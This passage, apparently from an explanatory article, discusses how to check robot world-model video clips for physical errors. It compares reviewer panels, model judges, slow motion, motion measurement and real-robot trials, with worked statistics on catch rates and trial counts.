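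A judge can also allow for faults it recognizes. When an object vanishes halfway through a task, a judge that can only answer "success" or "failure" counts this against the policy. Jeon and colleagues had their judge look for such faults in the video from the robot's wrist camera and score progress from 0 to 5 using the fixed cameras. This raised the rank correlation with the real leaderboard from 0.922 to 0.970.

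### Reviewing a thousand clips

Suppose an overseer still wants people to screen 1,000 clips, 5% of which are faulty. The earlier reviewer, with a 70% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, would flag 415 clips, but only 35 of them would be faulty.

An obvious response is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer flags 70% of faulty clips and 40% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, both will flag 49% of faulty clips (0.7²) and 16% of sound ones (0.4²).

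| A clip fails if | Faulty clips caught | Sound clips rejected | Correct rejections | Faulty share of passed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 35 | 380 | 8% | 2.6% |
| Both of two reviewers flag it | 24.5 | 152 | 14% | 3.1% |
| Either of two reviewers flags it | 45.5 | 608 | 7% | 1.3% |

Failing a clip only when both reviewers flag it raises the share of correct flags to about 14% but misses half of the faults. Failing a clip when either reviewer flags it catches most of the faults but also rejects nearly two thirds of the good clips.

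That waste may be acceptable for training data, because more clips are easy to generate. Rejecting clips is riskier when they are used to test a policy. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of its attempts, and reviewers reject 30% of the successes but 50% of the failures, because failures look stranger. Out of 100 clips, 35 successes and 25 failures remain, so the policy seems to succeed 58% of the time.

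These figures also assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful. Reviewers tend to accept the same unrealistically slow falls and watch the same part of the picture, and none of them can see a hidden property. Adding a model judge may not help much if it was trained on human ratings.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 faulty clips have visible faults, which each reviewer flags 90% of the time. The other 20 look exactly like sound clips, so reviewers flag them 40% of the time, the same rate at which they wrongly flag sound clips. One reviewer still catches 27 + 8 = 35 faulty clips, the same as before. If each reviewer had an independent 70% chance of catching any faulty clip, a large enough panel deciding by majority would catch nearly all 50. Because the reviewers share a blind spot, the panel would catch the 30 visible faults and miss the other 20, however many people joined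 it.

The two reviewers can also flag the same physically correct clips because the clips look strange. Requiring them to agree then removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests. A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Pairing a person with a program that measures gravity would probably achieve this.

### Which check catches which error

The table compares the main methods by the errors they can catch. "Ignored commands" are errors, like those of the noisy OpenVLA policy, where the motion is possible but the robot's commands would not have caused it.

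| Method | Visible errors that viewers overlook | Motion errors too small to see | Wrong hidden property | Ignored commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific questions | Often | No | Only if the question states the property | Only if the reviewer knows the commands |
| Slow motion | Mainly brief ones | Rarely | No | No |
| Reference clips | Often | Rarely by eye | If the filmed object has the same property | If the filmed robot had the same commands |
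| Motion measurement | Some | Yes, with good tracking and a known scale | If someone knows the real value | Yes, by comparing the robot's path with its commands |
| Real-world trials | If they change the result | If they change the result | If they change the result | If they change the result |

Specific questions take little effort to ask and suit errors that an engineer can predict. Asking "Do the fingers close around the object before it rises?" would direct a reviewer to the false grasp in *RoboWM-Bench*, while a general question about realism might not. Slow motion would also make the false grasp easier to notice, but it makes wrong speeds harder to judge.

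Engineers rarely have footage of the exact event, but a few recordings of typical events could still be useful if a program compares the generated clips with them.

People can sometimes check a hidden property by calculating it from measurements. A box that slides to a stop from speed *v* over a distance *d* has a friction coefficient of *v*²/(2*gd*). If a generated box starts at 1 m/s and slides 50 cm, the coefficient is 0.10. An engineer who measures 0.4 for the real box and table knows that the real box would stop after about 13 cm. The box's weight is harder to find because it cancels out of the calculation.

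Trials on a real robot can expose any error that affects the result, including errors nobody thought to look for. But they don't show which error was responsible, and many trials are needed. To be 95% confident that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, an engineer needs about 60 successes in a row. At the pace of the real-robot test that Ma and colleagues cite, 60 trials would take about two and a half hours of human work for each policy and task, which is feasible for a few policies but not for hundreds.

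Engineers could use the world model to shortlist policies and then test the best ones in the real world. The top-scoring policies most need real-world tests, because picking the highest scores from a large group also favours policies that happened to benefit from the model's errors.

A few paired trials can also correct a world model that consistently scores policies too low or too high, but the correction may not work for a different policy. WorldGym's early version scored the original OpenVLA about 25 points too low. Adding 25 points to its score for the slightly noisy version of OpenVLA would give 75%, but that policy actually succeeded 9% of the time.
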